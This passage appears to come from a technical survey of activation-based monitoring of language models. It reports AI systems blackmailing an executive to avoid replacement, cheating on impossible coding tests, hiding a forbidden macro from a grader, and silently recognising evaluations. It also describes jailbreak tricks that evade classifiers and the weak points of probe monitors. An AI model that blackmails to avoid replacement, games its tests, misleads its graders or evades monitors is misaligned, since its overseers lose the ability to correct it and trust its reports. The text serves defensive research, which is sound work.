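In Anthropic's example, the desperation signal was low during the first attempt and rose with each failure, so a reading before the first answer token may show no difference between the prompts. The developer should take a second reading after a failed attempt. Each agent would write different code on its own, so the comparison is fairer if the developer records one failed attempt, replays it under all three system prompts, and reads the activation just before the agent's next turn.

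The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Desperation after a failed attempt | Cheats on impossible tasks | Gives up on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.1 | 40% | 2% |
| Permission to report | 1.4 | 15% | 9% |
| Permission, must name the conflict | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |

The second prompt leads to the least cheating, but the best choice depends on how often impossible tasks occur. If they make up 50 of every 1,000 tasks, the second prompt prevents about 12 cases of cheating but causes about 66 extra failures on solvable tasks. The third prevents about 11 and causes about 10, so it is the better choice for most products. The desperation readings of 1.4 and 1.5 are not enough to choose between the prompts, because they contain no information about solvable tasks.

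Even a result like this would not confirm the hypothesis, since the permission may work simply because the agent follows instructions, with the drop in desperation as a side effect. To test this, the developer can keep the control prompt and steer against the desperation direction until the reading falls from 2.1 to 1.4. If cheating then drops to around 15%, lower desperation is enough to explain the prompt's effect. If it only drops to 35%, most of the effect comes from something else, and the developer should not use the desperation reading to guide later changes to the wording.

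## Screening live traffic for misuse

Careful prompts reduce bad answers, but users who want harmful ones will keep looking for wording that gets around the prompts. A probe that runs while the model works can catch some of these attempts, but it has to judge unfinished conversations, almost all of which are harmless.

### From token scores to a decision

The probe scores every token of the user's message and of the answer as soon as the model has computed its activation. Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the service smooths them, for example with a moving average that needs only one stored number:

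new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current score

Suppose the running average of token scores is −3 and the alarm threshold is 2. One stray token with a score of 10 raises the average to only −1.7. If the scores rise to 5 and stay there, the average crosses the threshold at the tenth token. Heavier smoothing prevents more false alarms but lets the model write more harmful text before the alarm goes off.

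The alarm goes off if the signal crosses the threshold even once in a conversation, so developers should choose the threshold using whole harmless conversations rather than single tokens. They also have to decide what an alarm does. Stopping the answer prevents harm, but every false alarm then denies a harmless user an answer. Logging the conversation doesn't interrupt the user, but it only helps later, for example when one account sets off alarms day after day. Escalating to a slower, more accurate check is a compromise. A false alarm then uses some computation and perhaps causes a short delay, so the developer can set a low threshold that catches more misuse.

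A service can't take back text the user has already read, so when a few sentences could do damage, it has to hold each token until the probe has scored it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic detects jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's earlier system used two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

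Attackers found two ways around the earlier design. They could hide a forbidden question from the prompt classifier by scattering it across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble and answer it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling reagents "food flavorings", so that it looked harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. Such tricks make the model less capable. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between the two results worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce accuracy even less.

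Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the team built a cascade, in which a lighter first stage checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. The first stage was initially a small language model, but in the final system it is a linear probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra compute.

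The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads that model's activations throughout the exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the classifier scores it at −2, the final score is 0.75. If both score an exchange at 3, the final score is 3. With a refusal threshold of 1, only the second exchange would end in a refusal.

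| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving that Anthropic reports compares the last row with the exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software account for a good part of it. The step from the third row to the fourth, which adds the probe, is a factor of eight. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the original system's 0.38%, but the two designs just before the final one had even lower rates, so the probe did not reduce refusals. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in December 2025 in a shadow deployment,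 which runs a system on real traffic alongside the existing safeguards.

### Training a probe for unfinished answers

Each exchange in the training data has one label, but the probe must score every token, and a harmful exchange often begins innocently. An ordinary loss would train the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight each position's loss in proportion to e^(average score). If three positions have averages of −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no increase in loss. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the loss comes from the highest-scoring position, which is the one that would cause a false alarm.

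The probe also reads every layer at once, unlike the single-layer probes built by Google and by McKenzie and colleagues. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the attack success rate against an all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was about 1.4%, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

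Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the attacks were less similar than the two language models' rankings, so the probe seems to pick up information that the classifier misses.

### What the attackers tried

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Testers tried to get the model to answer eight CBRN questions. An attack counted as a serious jailbreak if it drew answers to more than five, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack drew answers to all eight questions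 at that level of detail.

One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is not enough evidence that the final system is harder to break than its predecessors. At the separate classifiers' rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for either intermediate design, the average would be 1.7. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and the payment rules between campaigns. The results do suggest that the final system needs much less compute without any visible loss of robustness.

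Test results also depend on who is attacking. No tester in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got past the earlier two-stage cascade and drew fully detailed answers to all the questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The tests covered only CBRN questions. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the system with Google's Gemini probes for cyberattacks, a harder subject. On that subject, known jailbreaks still got past every method more than 1% of the time.

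### Rare harm and false alarms

When harm is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its test results are excellent. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A probe that detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

A second stage removes most of the false alarms. If it detects 90% of harmful exchanges and also has a 1% false positive rate, it keeps about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 46% of the remaining alarms are correct. At five minutes of human review per alarm, the work falls from 841 hours to under 16.

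This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently. In practice, the second stage is often more likely to wrongly flag a harmless exchange if the probe has already done so. A toxicology student's question about nerve agents is likely to set off almost any detector, and both stages may have been trained on the same examples. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, 2,000 false alarms remain instead of 100, and only 4% of the alarms are correct.

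Errors shared by the two stages affect detection much less than they affect false alarms. The probe misses 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the second stage alone would miss 10, so together they catch between 85 and 90, depending on how much their misses overlap. The number of false alarms left after both stages could range from zero to 9,999. Developers should therefore measure the second stage's false positive rate on harmless exchanges that the probe has flagged, rather than rely on its rate on ordinary traffic.

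Anthropic's figures for the earlier cascade allow a rough check of whether its two stages flagged traffic independently. The team set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when used alone. About 10% of production traffic reached that stage, so if the stages were independent, the cascade would refuse about 0.01% of traffic. The measured rate was 0.036%. Production traffic differs from WildChat, and some of the refusals must have been correct, but the higher rate is consistent with the stages sharing errors. In the final system, the stages are dependent by design because the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score.

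At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 refusals. If only 100 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes. That many mistakes may be acceptable when screening for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, but an operator who banned every refused user would mostly be banning innocent people.

An attacker needs to fool only one stage, because the classifier checks just the exchanges that the probe flags. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the system ultimately refuses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also puts the check that takes the least compute first when monitoring the company's own agents, listing activation probes as the first layer, before a model-based reviewer.

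### Rules built from smaller concepts

Another way to reduce false alarms is to define the target more narrowly. A probe trained on a hate speech dataset may flag any discussion of ethnicity, because ethnicity is a common subject in its positive examples. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a detector for 23 smaller concepts, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax, and combine them in rules that a person can read. Their rule for phishing messages, which trick people into giving away information, amounts to

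refuse if creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

GPT-4.1 generated 300 short texts for each concept to train the detector. The guarded model was told to think about the concept while revising each text, and its activations were recorded as it wrote. A small network learned to recognise the concepts from these activations. In use, the system records which concepts have appeared in the conversation and checks them against the rules. An operator can write a new rule from existing concepts without any further training, and each alarm shows which rule and which words triggered it.

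The team tested nine types of misuse on Mistral-7B, with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects for each type. The rules had an average false positive rate close to zero, compared with 7% for a classifier trained directly on the types of misuse. For phishing, the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and the rule flagged almost none. GPT-4, reading the text with instructions about what to look for, did as well as the rules on plain conversations. When the team surrounded the harmful content with chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those that produced election propaganda. The rules still caught more than 85% of the conversations of every type.

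The rules did worse on ordinary conversations, flagging 0.8% of one public dataset and 8.8% of another, UltraChat. At the higher rate, a million conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms. GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the related harmless conversations, so the near-zero false-alarm rate on those conversations may not carry over to other writing.

Some rules are also broader than they look. The election rule applies whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, including when it helps a pupil with an essay. Because the system usually keeps a record of concepts for the whole conversation, a user who asks for a birthday invitation and later gets instructions to click on a menu could set off the phishing rule. Requiring the concepts to appear close together should prevent some of these errors, but the system could then miss scams that develop slowly.

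### Detecting cyber misuse as it happens

Agents that work on computer systems make screening harder because a session can run for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the harmful part may be one command in the middle of legitimate work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built to detect such misuse at Reflection AI, whose Beam model has 501 billion parameters.

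A language model divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled the chunks separately. The training set contained more than a million labelled chunks from real use, outside suppliers and an automated attacker. The probe reads one layer and has about 350,000 weights. It keeps a memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so an instruction to overwrite a database can score differently depending on what came before.

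Training on chunk labels made probes much better at finding harmful requests. The team compared probes using a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates below 10%, where random guessing scores 0.5. In a typical comparison, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90, while an otherwise identical probe trained on one label per session scored 0.64. The session-label probe was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

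The main test used 6,282 new sessions. The team set thresholds that flagged at most 5% or 1% of harmless sessions in separate validation data. They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model prompted with the cyber policy.

| | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
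| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the looser setting, the two monitors found almost the same share of harmful sessions. The probe was better at finding where the harm occurred, and at detecting harmful sessions under the stricter setting. The comparison is biased towards the probe because it learned from labels produced by the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions.

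Alerts did not always come in time. At the 5% setting, the probe's first alert came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful sessions, before it in 10%, and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert. A late alert can still prevent the rest of an attack, but the agent may already have run a damaging command. Some of the early alerts may be correct, because the researchers found that many flagged chunks labelled harmless in these sessions appeared to contain harm.

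Performance also depended on where the sessions came from. At the 1% setting, the probe detected 92% of harmful sessions from the automated attacker but only 73% of those from real use. Adding data from real use and suppliers to the training set considerably improved detection on those sources, with little loss elsewhere. For requests that weren't part of a long session, the prompted language models outperformed the probe at low false positive rates.

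On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a public dataset, the probe raised false alarms in 0.56% at the 5% setting, and Kimi K3 in 0.03%. Even at 0.56%, the probe would raise about 5,600 false alarms and 94 true ones in a million sessions, assuming 100 were harmful and the detection rate matched the main test. It would therefore need a second stage, or a mild response such as steering the model towards a safe answer.

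An automated system called Shade had attacked Beam 15,507 times and succeeded 1,282 times. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe running. It flagged all but 87, which would reduce Shade's success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and it flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer. The missed attacks covered 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. But Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe resists an attacker who adapts.

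### The cost of waiting for a score

Such a probe needs very little computation compared with the model itself, but waiting for its scores takes time. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect with Beam on four GPUs serving 64 users at once, releasing each token only after its score had arrived. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on a fifth GPU of its own, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because five GPUs were producing slightly less than four had.

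Rozenfeld and colleagues measured a smaller delay for GAVEL, which added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds needed for each token. They ran a much smaller model on a single GPU, so their result is weak evidence of the delay on a busy service.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes inside the software that serves a model. Its main choice is whether probes read the model's activations inline or asynchronously. With inline reading, the model waits for the probe's result, and the probe can stop the answer. With asynchronous reading, activations go into a queue and the model carries on, so a slow probe doesn't delay the user, but its result may come too late to block the answer. The two work well together, with a fast inline probe to block answers and slower asynchronous probes for logging.

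An inline probe can hang or crash, so the operator may set a time limit, for example 250 milliseconds, and decide in advance whether the answer then continues unchecked (failing open) or is stopped (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked text would be worse than a cut-off answer. If the probe breaks, failing closed causes an outage, while failing open leaves users unprotected unless there is another safeguard. Khatri advises against relying on a probe alone.

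After five failures in a row, the library sends a warning and waits for the probe with no time limit. The operator needs to notice the warning because the rule for timeouts no longer applies.

When an asynchronous queue fills up, the library can discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed to write a token. Discarding kept the model at normal speed, but about half of the activations never reached the probe. Waiting preserved them all but cut output by 53%. For a misuse monitor, discarded activations mean unscreened text, so the log should record the number discarded alongside the scores.

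Large services also process many users' requests in one batch. In vLLM, a widely used serving engine, waiting for one user's probe delays every request in the batch. A decision to stop generation takes effect at least one token late, because the engine finishes its current step first. Khatri measured overhead only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight inline probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model took. On hardware that produced a token every 10 milliseconds, the same delay would add 13%.

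The most dangerous faults raise no error. For some models, vLLM returns a layer's activation in two parts that must be added together. If a program reads only the first part, the probe receives numbers unlike those it was trained on but still produces normal-looking scores. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Khatri guards against the vLLM fault by running the same prompt through two serving systems and checking that the activations match at every token to within 0.1%. The labelled test set that developers rerun after each model update can also catch such faults if they send it through the live service after each software update.

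## Warning signs before a model misbehaves

A model can misbehave without encouragement from a user, for example when a coding agent cheats on its tests. Operators want a warning before the agent does damage. Several studies from 2026 found internal signals that rise around the time of such behaviour. These signals might indicate misconduct already under way, predict misconduct that has not started, or help cause it, and showing each of these requires different evidence.

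### Recognising, predicting and causing

| Claim about the signal | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises misconduct under way | Readings while the model misbehaves | Readings during similar honest work |
| It predicts misconduct | Readings before the misconduct starts | Runs that reach the same point and stay honest, and a monitor that reads only the text so far |
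| It helps to cause misconduct | How often the model misbehaves when researchers change the signal | Equally large changes in random directions |

Prediction is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose researchers take 50 runs in which an agent cheated, line them up at the first token of the cheat, and find that a signal rises over the 100 tokens before it. If the signal rises just as much when an agent struggles and then honestly gives up, it is only evidence that the task is hard, not a warning that the agent will cheat.

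The comparison with text matters because agents often write down what they are about to do. Suppose an agent writes that the checker only tests for equality, and 40 tokens later begins to write code that exploits this. A monitor reading the text could raise the alarm at that remark, so a probe that crosses its threshold 45 tokens before the exploit leads the text by only 5 tokens. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) includes this comparison in an audit for activation monitors on AI agents, which compares each monitor with what an observer could have seen at the same moment. It cautions that outperforming this observer shows only that a monitor predicts better, not that it reads some private state of the model or a cause of the behaviour.

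An operator doesn't always need to predict misbehaviour before it starts. Cheating code has no effect until the agent runs or submits it, so if the agent takes 300 tokens to write the code, a monitor that recognises the cheat after 50 still leaves time to stop it. Prediction is more useful when the text itself is harmful, or when a single short command can cause the harm.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

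The desperation signal in the coding-agent example comes from an April 2026 Anthropic study. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and used them to find a direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Persona vectors come from a similar procedure, but the trait is expressed in the assistant's own answers rather than by a character in a story.

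A vector built this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check this, the researchers ran the vectors over a large, varied set of documents, and each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" reading just before the model's answer went up and the "calm" reading went down. No emotional word had changed, so the readings must depend on what the number means. The test doesn't establish that "afraid" is the best label, though, because a vector for danger to the user would behave the same way.

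The vectors also affected the model's choices. The team listed 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant (such as helping to defraud elderly people), and offered them to the model in pairs. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option. Anthropic stresses that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

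The vectors are mostly local, which is the main difficulty for monitoring. They track whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write, and that emotion may not be the assistant's. When Claude writes a story, the readings follow the character and may return to the assistant at the end. A high desperation reading therefore doesn't measure the assistant's state over a whole session. Post-training also changes how strongly the vectors respond. In Sonnet 4.5 it increased "broody" and "gloomy" and decreased "enthusiastic", so an operator would have to recalibrate any threshold after each training run.

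### Desperation in the blackmail and coding tests

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active while the model read other people's desperate emails, such as the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The vector became active again as the model wrote its reasoning, and spiked when the model noted that seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Once the model went back to sending routine emails, the vector's activation returned to normal.

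Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22% of runs. The released model rarely does this. Steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. Steering away from calm produced some extreme replies, including one in which the model wrote that the choice was "blackmail or death".

Other emotions had less orderly effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Turning down an unpleasant emotion can also make a model less safe. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.

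The coding tests had requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, it identified a mathematical property that all the tests shared and wrote a shortcut that passed them but did not work in general. The desperation signal rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered the shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed.

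The model's written reasoning did not always reveal this. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it cheated more often, and its text included outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. An operator watching the written reasoning for signs of distress would have had no warning in those cases.

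In this example, the researchers artificially induced desperation, with nothing in the conversation to provoke it. Desperation that builds up over several failed attempts may leave more traces in the text. The cheating was also still visible in the code, so the operator would lose the early sign of pressure, but a monitor that looks for the exploit could still find it.

### Why steering results do not measure an alarm

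The steering experiments are good evidence that desperation helps to cause blackmail and cheating, but they do not measure how often an alarm based on desperation would be right. In steering, researchers set the level of the signal and record what the model does. An operator relying on an alarm has to infer what the model will do from a level that varies by itself.

Suppose steering an agent towards desperation raises its rate of cheating from 20% to 40% in each of two products. In the first, the measured level of desperation might pass the alarm threshold in 90% of the runs that end in cheating and 5% of the honest ones. In the second, where honest runs also involve many failed attempts, the figures might be 90% and 60%. Steering has the same effect in both products, but the second alarm would be almost useless because it would go off in most honest runs.

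Anthropic's examples suggest that an alarm based on the "desperate" vector would produce false alarms. The vector was active when Claude read about someone else's desperation, and also when it noticed, late in a coding session, that it was running out of tokens. A support line for people in debt or distress would trigger the alarm often. To measure its accuracy, researchers would have to record readings on ordinary traffic and count how many high readings are followed by misconduct and how many are not.

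Anthropic proposes using the vectors as an early warning that would trigger closer scrutiny of a model's output. It argues that desperation can arise in many situations, so one signal might cover more than a list of specific bad behaviours. That breadth also makes false alarms likely. A developer who already knows which behaviour to look for, such as special treatment of test inputs, would do better to start with a probe for it.

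### A monitor built before the model learns to cheat

Training a probe to detect cheating requires examples of cheating, and developers would rather not wait for the model to cheat to get them. They can ask a model to write examples, but cheating written on request may be represented differently inside the model from cheating it learned in training.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that did almost no reward hacking at first. Another group had trained it for 360 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed test system. The trained model could earn the reward by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the test process with a success code, or altering the test report. Its instructions described these flaws and told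 it not to exploit them, but it often did.

The monitor had to be ready before any of this happened. A separate language model wrote three kinds of text: reasoning that adopts an exploit, reasoning that considers one but solves the problem honestly, and honest work that never mentions one. Without the second kind, a monitor could succeed by detecting any mention of an exploit. The researchers ran the texts through the original model and recorded its activations.

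They used a more elaborate detector than a linear probe. An encoder reads one layer's activations for all the tokens so far and compresses them into a short list of numbers, which the researchers call a macrostate. A second network predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Training minimises

loss = error in predicting the next macrostate + λ × error in labelling cheating

where λ sets how much the labels count. The prediction term encourages the macrostate to keep whatever helps to follow the model's progress through a problem. The cheating score is the sigmoid of the macrostate's first number.

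The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to 553 answers from the trained model. For single tokens, its AUROC was 0.995. When they flagged every answer with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, the monitor found all the answers that contained a hack and wrongly flagged 14 others. Ten of the 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, including one in which the model decided to cheat but never submitted code. The monitor also outperformed a linear probe and a difference-in-means method trained on the same data.

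In this experiment, a monitor built on synthetic examples of cheating could detect cheating learned in training. The conditions were favourable because the synthetic texts covered the same three exploits that the test system allowed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would detect an exploit nobody had anticipated. The token score also leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers did not label passages in which the model only considered hacking. Wong and colleagues' hallucination probe, built on less closely matched data, transferred poorly. Transfer is likely to improve as the prepared examples more closely match the loophole, and a developer can often list the loopholes in a test system in advance.

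*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained only on reward hacks and one trained on none. It then tests the monitor on versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacks. This avoids the mismatch between text written on request and the model's own behaviour. But the two versions may differ in other ways, such as style, and a monitor could learn those differences instead. The method also requires a model that has already learned to cheat, which is too late for a developer who wants protection before the first hack.

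### How early the signal rises

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also looked at timing, using a version of the encoder trained without labels for cheating. They grouped its macrostates into clusters and had a language model name each cluster from samples of text. In one problem, the model had to write a number as a sum of six numbers made up of the digits 0, 4 and 7. During its answer, it moved from the cluster for mathematical reasoning to the one for reasoning about the test system, and then to the one for writing the exploit.

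The team aligned the hacked answers at the first token labelled as hacking. On average, the macrostates began to resemble those typical of hacking before that token. This is only weak evidence that the macrostates predict hacking. The average covers only answers in which the model hacked, so it can't show how often the same shift occurs without hacking. The labels also start where the model commits to the exploit, so the period before them includes any passage in which it openly considers cheating. A monitor that reads the text could detect that passage too.

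For detection, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare their method only with others that read activations. To measure lead time fairly, a researcher would run an activation monitor and a text monitor on every prefix of the same answers, set both to the same false positive rate on honest answers, and count the tokens between their alarms. If the activation monitor usually fired 60 tokens earlier, the lead at 50 tokens per second would be just over a second, which an automatic system could use but a person could not.

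### Natural language autoencoders

Probes and emotion vectors need a concept chosen in advance, and SAE features need labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns an activation directly into a few paragraphs of English.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor. The measure of success is

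fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained the verbaliser to produce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This alone explained 0.3 to 0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to use those explanations better.

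This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

One test gives some causal evidence. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.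 The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than simply pushing the model towards certain words.

Anthropic has used the method on models before release. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was instructed not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The method's explanations described a grader and the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output did not mention a grader or misleading one. In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

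### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Tests of a model's behaviour are less informative if the model recognises them. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the executive. Its reasoning in one transcript never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but the NLA's explanations of that transcript described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model.

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, had the NLA explain them, and had another model judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

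The method marked 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test. The comparison with coding sessions is rough, because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

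Stronger evidence comes from two experiments that should change the measured awareness if the NLA is detecting it. Steering the model towards the idea of being in a test raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. The team also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. The NLA therefore detects something related to awareness of testing, even when the model doesn't mention it.

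How much awareness there is remains unclear, partly because the percentage depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation wrongly refers to a test 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, then sampling 50 explanations per transcript will wrongly mark 5% of transcripts, and sampling 500 will wrongly mark 39%. Sampling can also miss real cases. On the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA marked, probably because it did so in a short passage that the 50 sampled tokens rarely hit. The NLA did not detect awareness even from the tokens right next to such a passage. The team recommends using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

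The explanations also contain many false statements. On a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked that way, so they need support from another method, such as steering or changing the prompt.

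The choice of layer matters too. The team tried NLAs on the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models. With an NLA from just before the middle of the network, an AI investigator could identify the underlying cause without access to the training data. SAEs trained on generic text did not help it do this. Explanations from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never reward models as such. So an explanation that doesn't mention a motive is poor evidence that the motive is absent.

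NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything. The verbaliser is as large as the model it explains, and it generates up to several hundred tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining 50 activations means generating 15,000 tokens. That is reasonable for an investigation or a sample of transcripts. For live traffic, it is better to use an NLA to identify what to look for and then train a probe to detect it. The researchers note that a linear probe might detect unspoken test awareness as well.

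### The declining value of written reasoning

Reading the chain of thought takes fewer resources than any of these methods and remains the obvious alternative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from several AI companies and research organisations, recommended investing in it as a safeguard but warned that it might be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the warning was justified.

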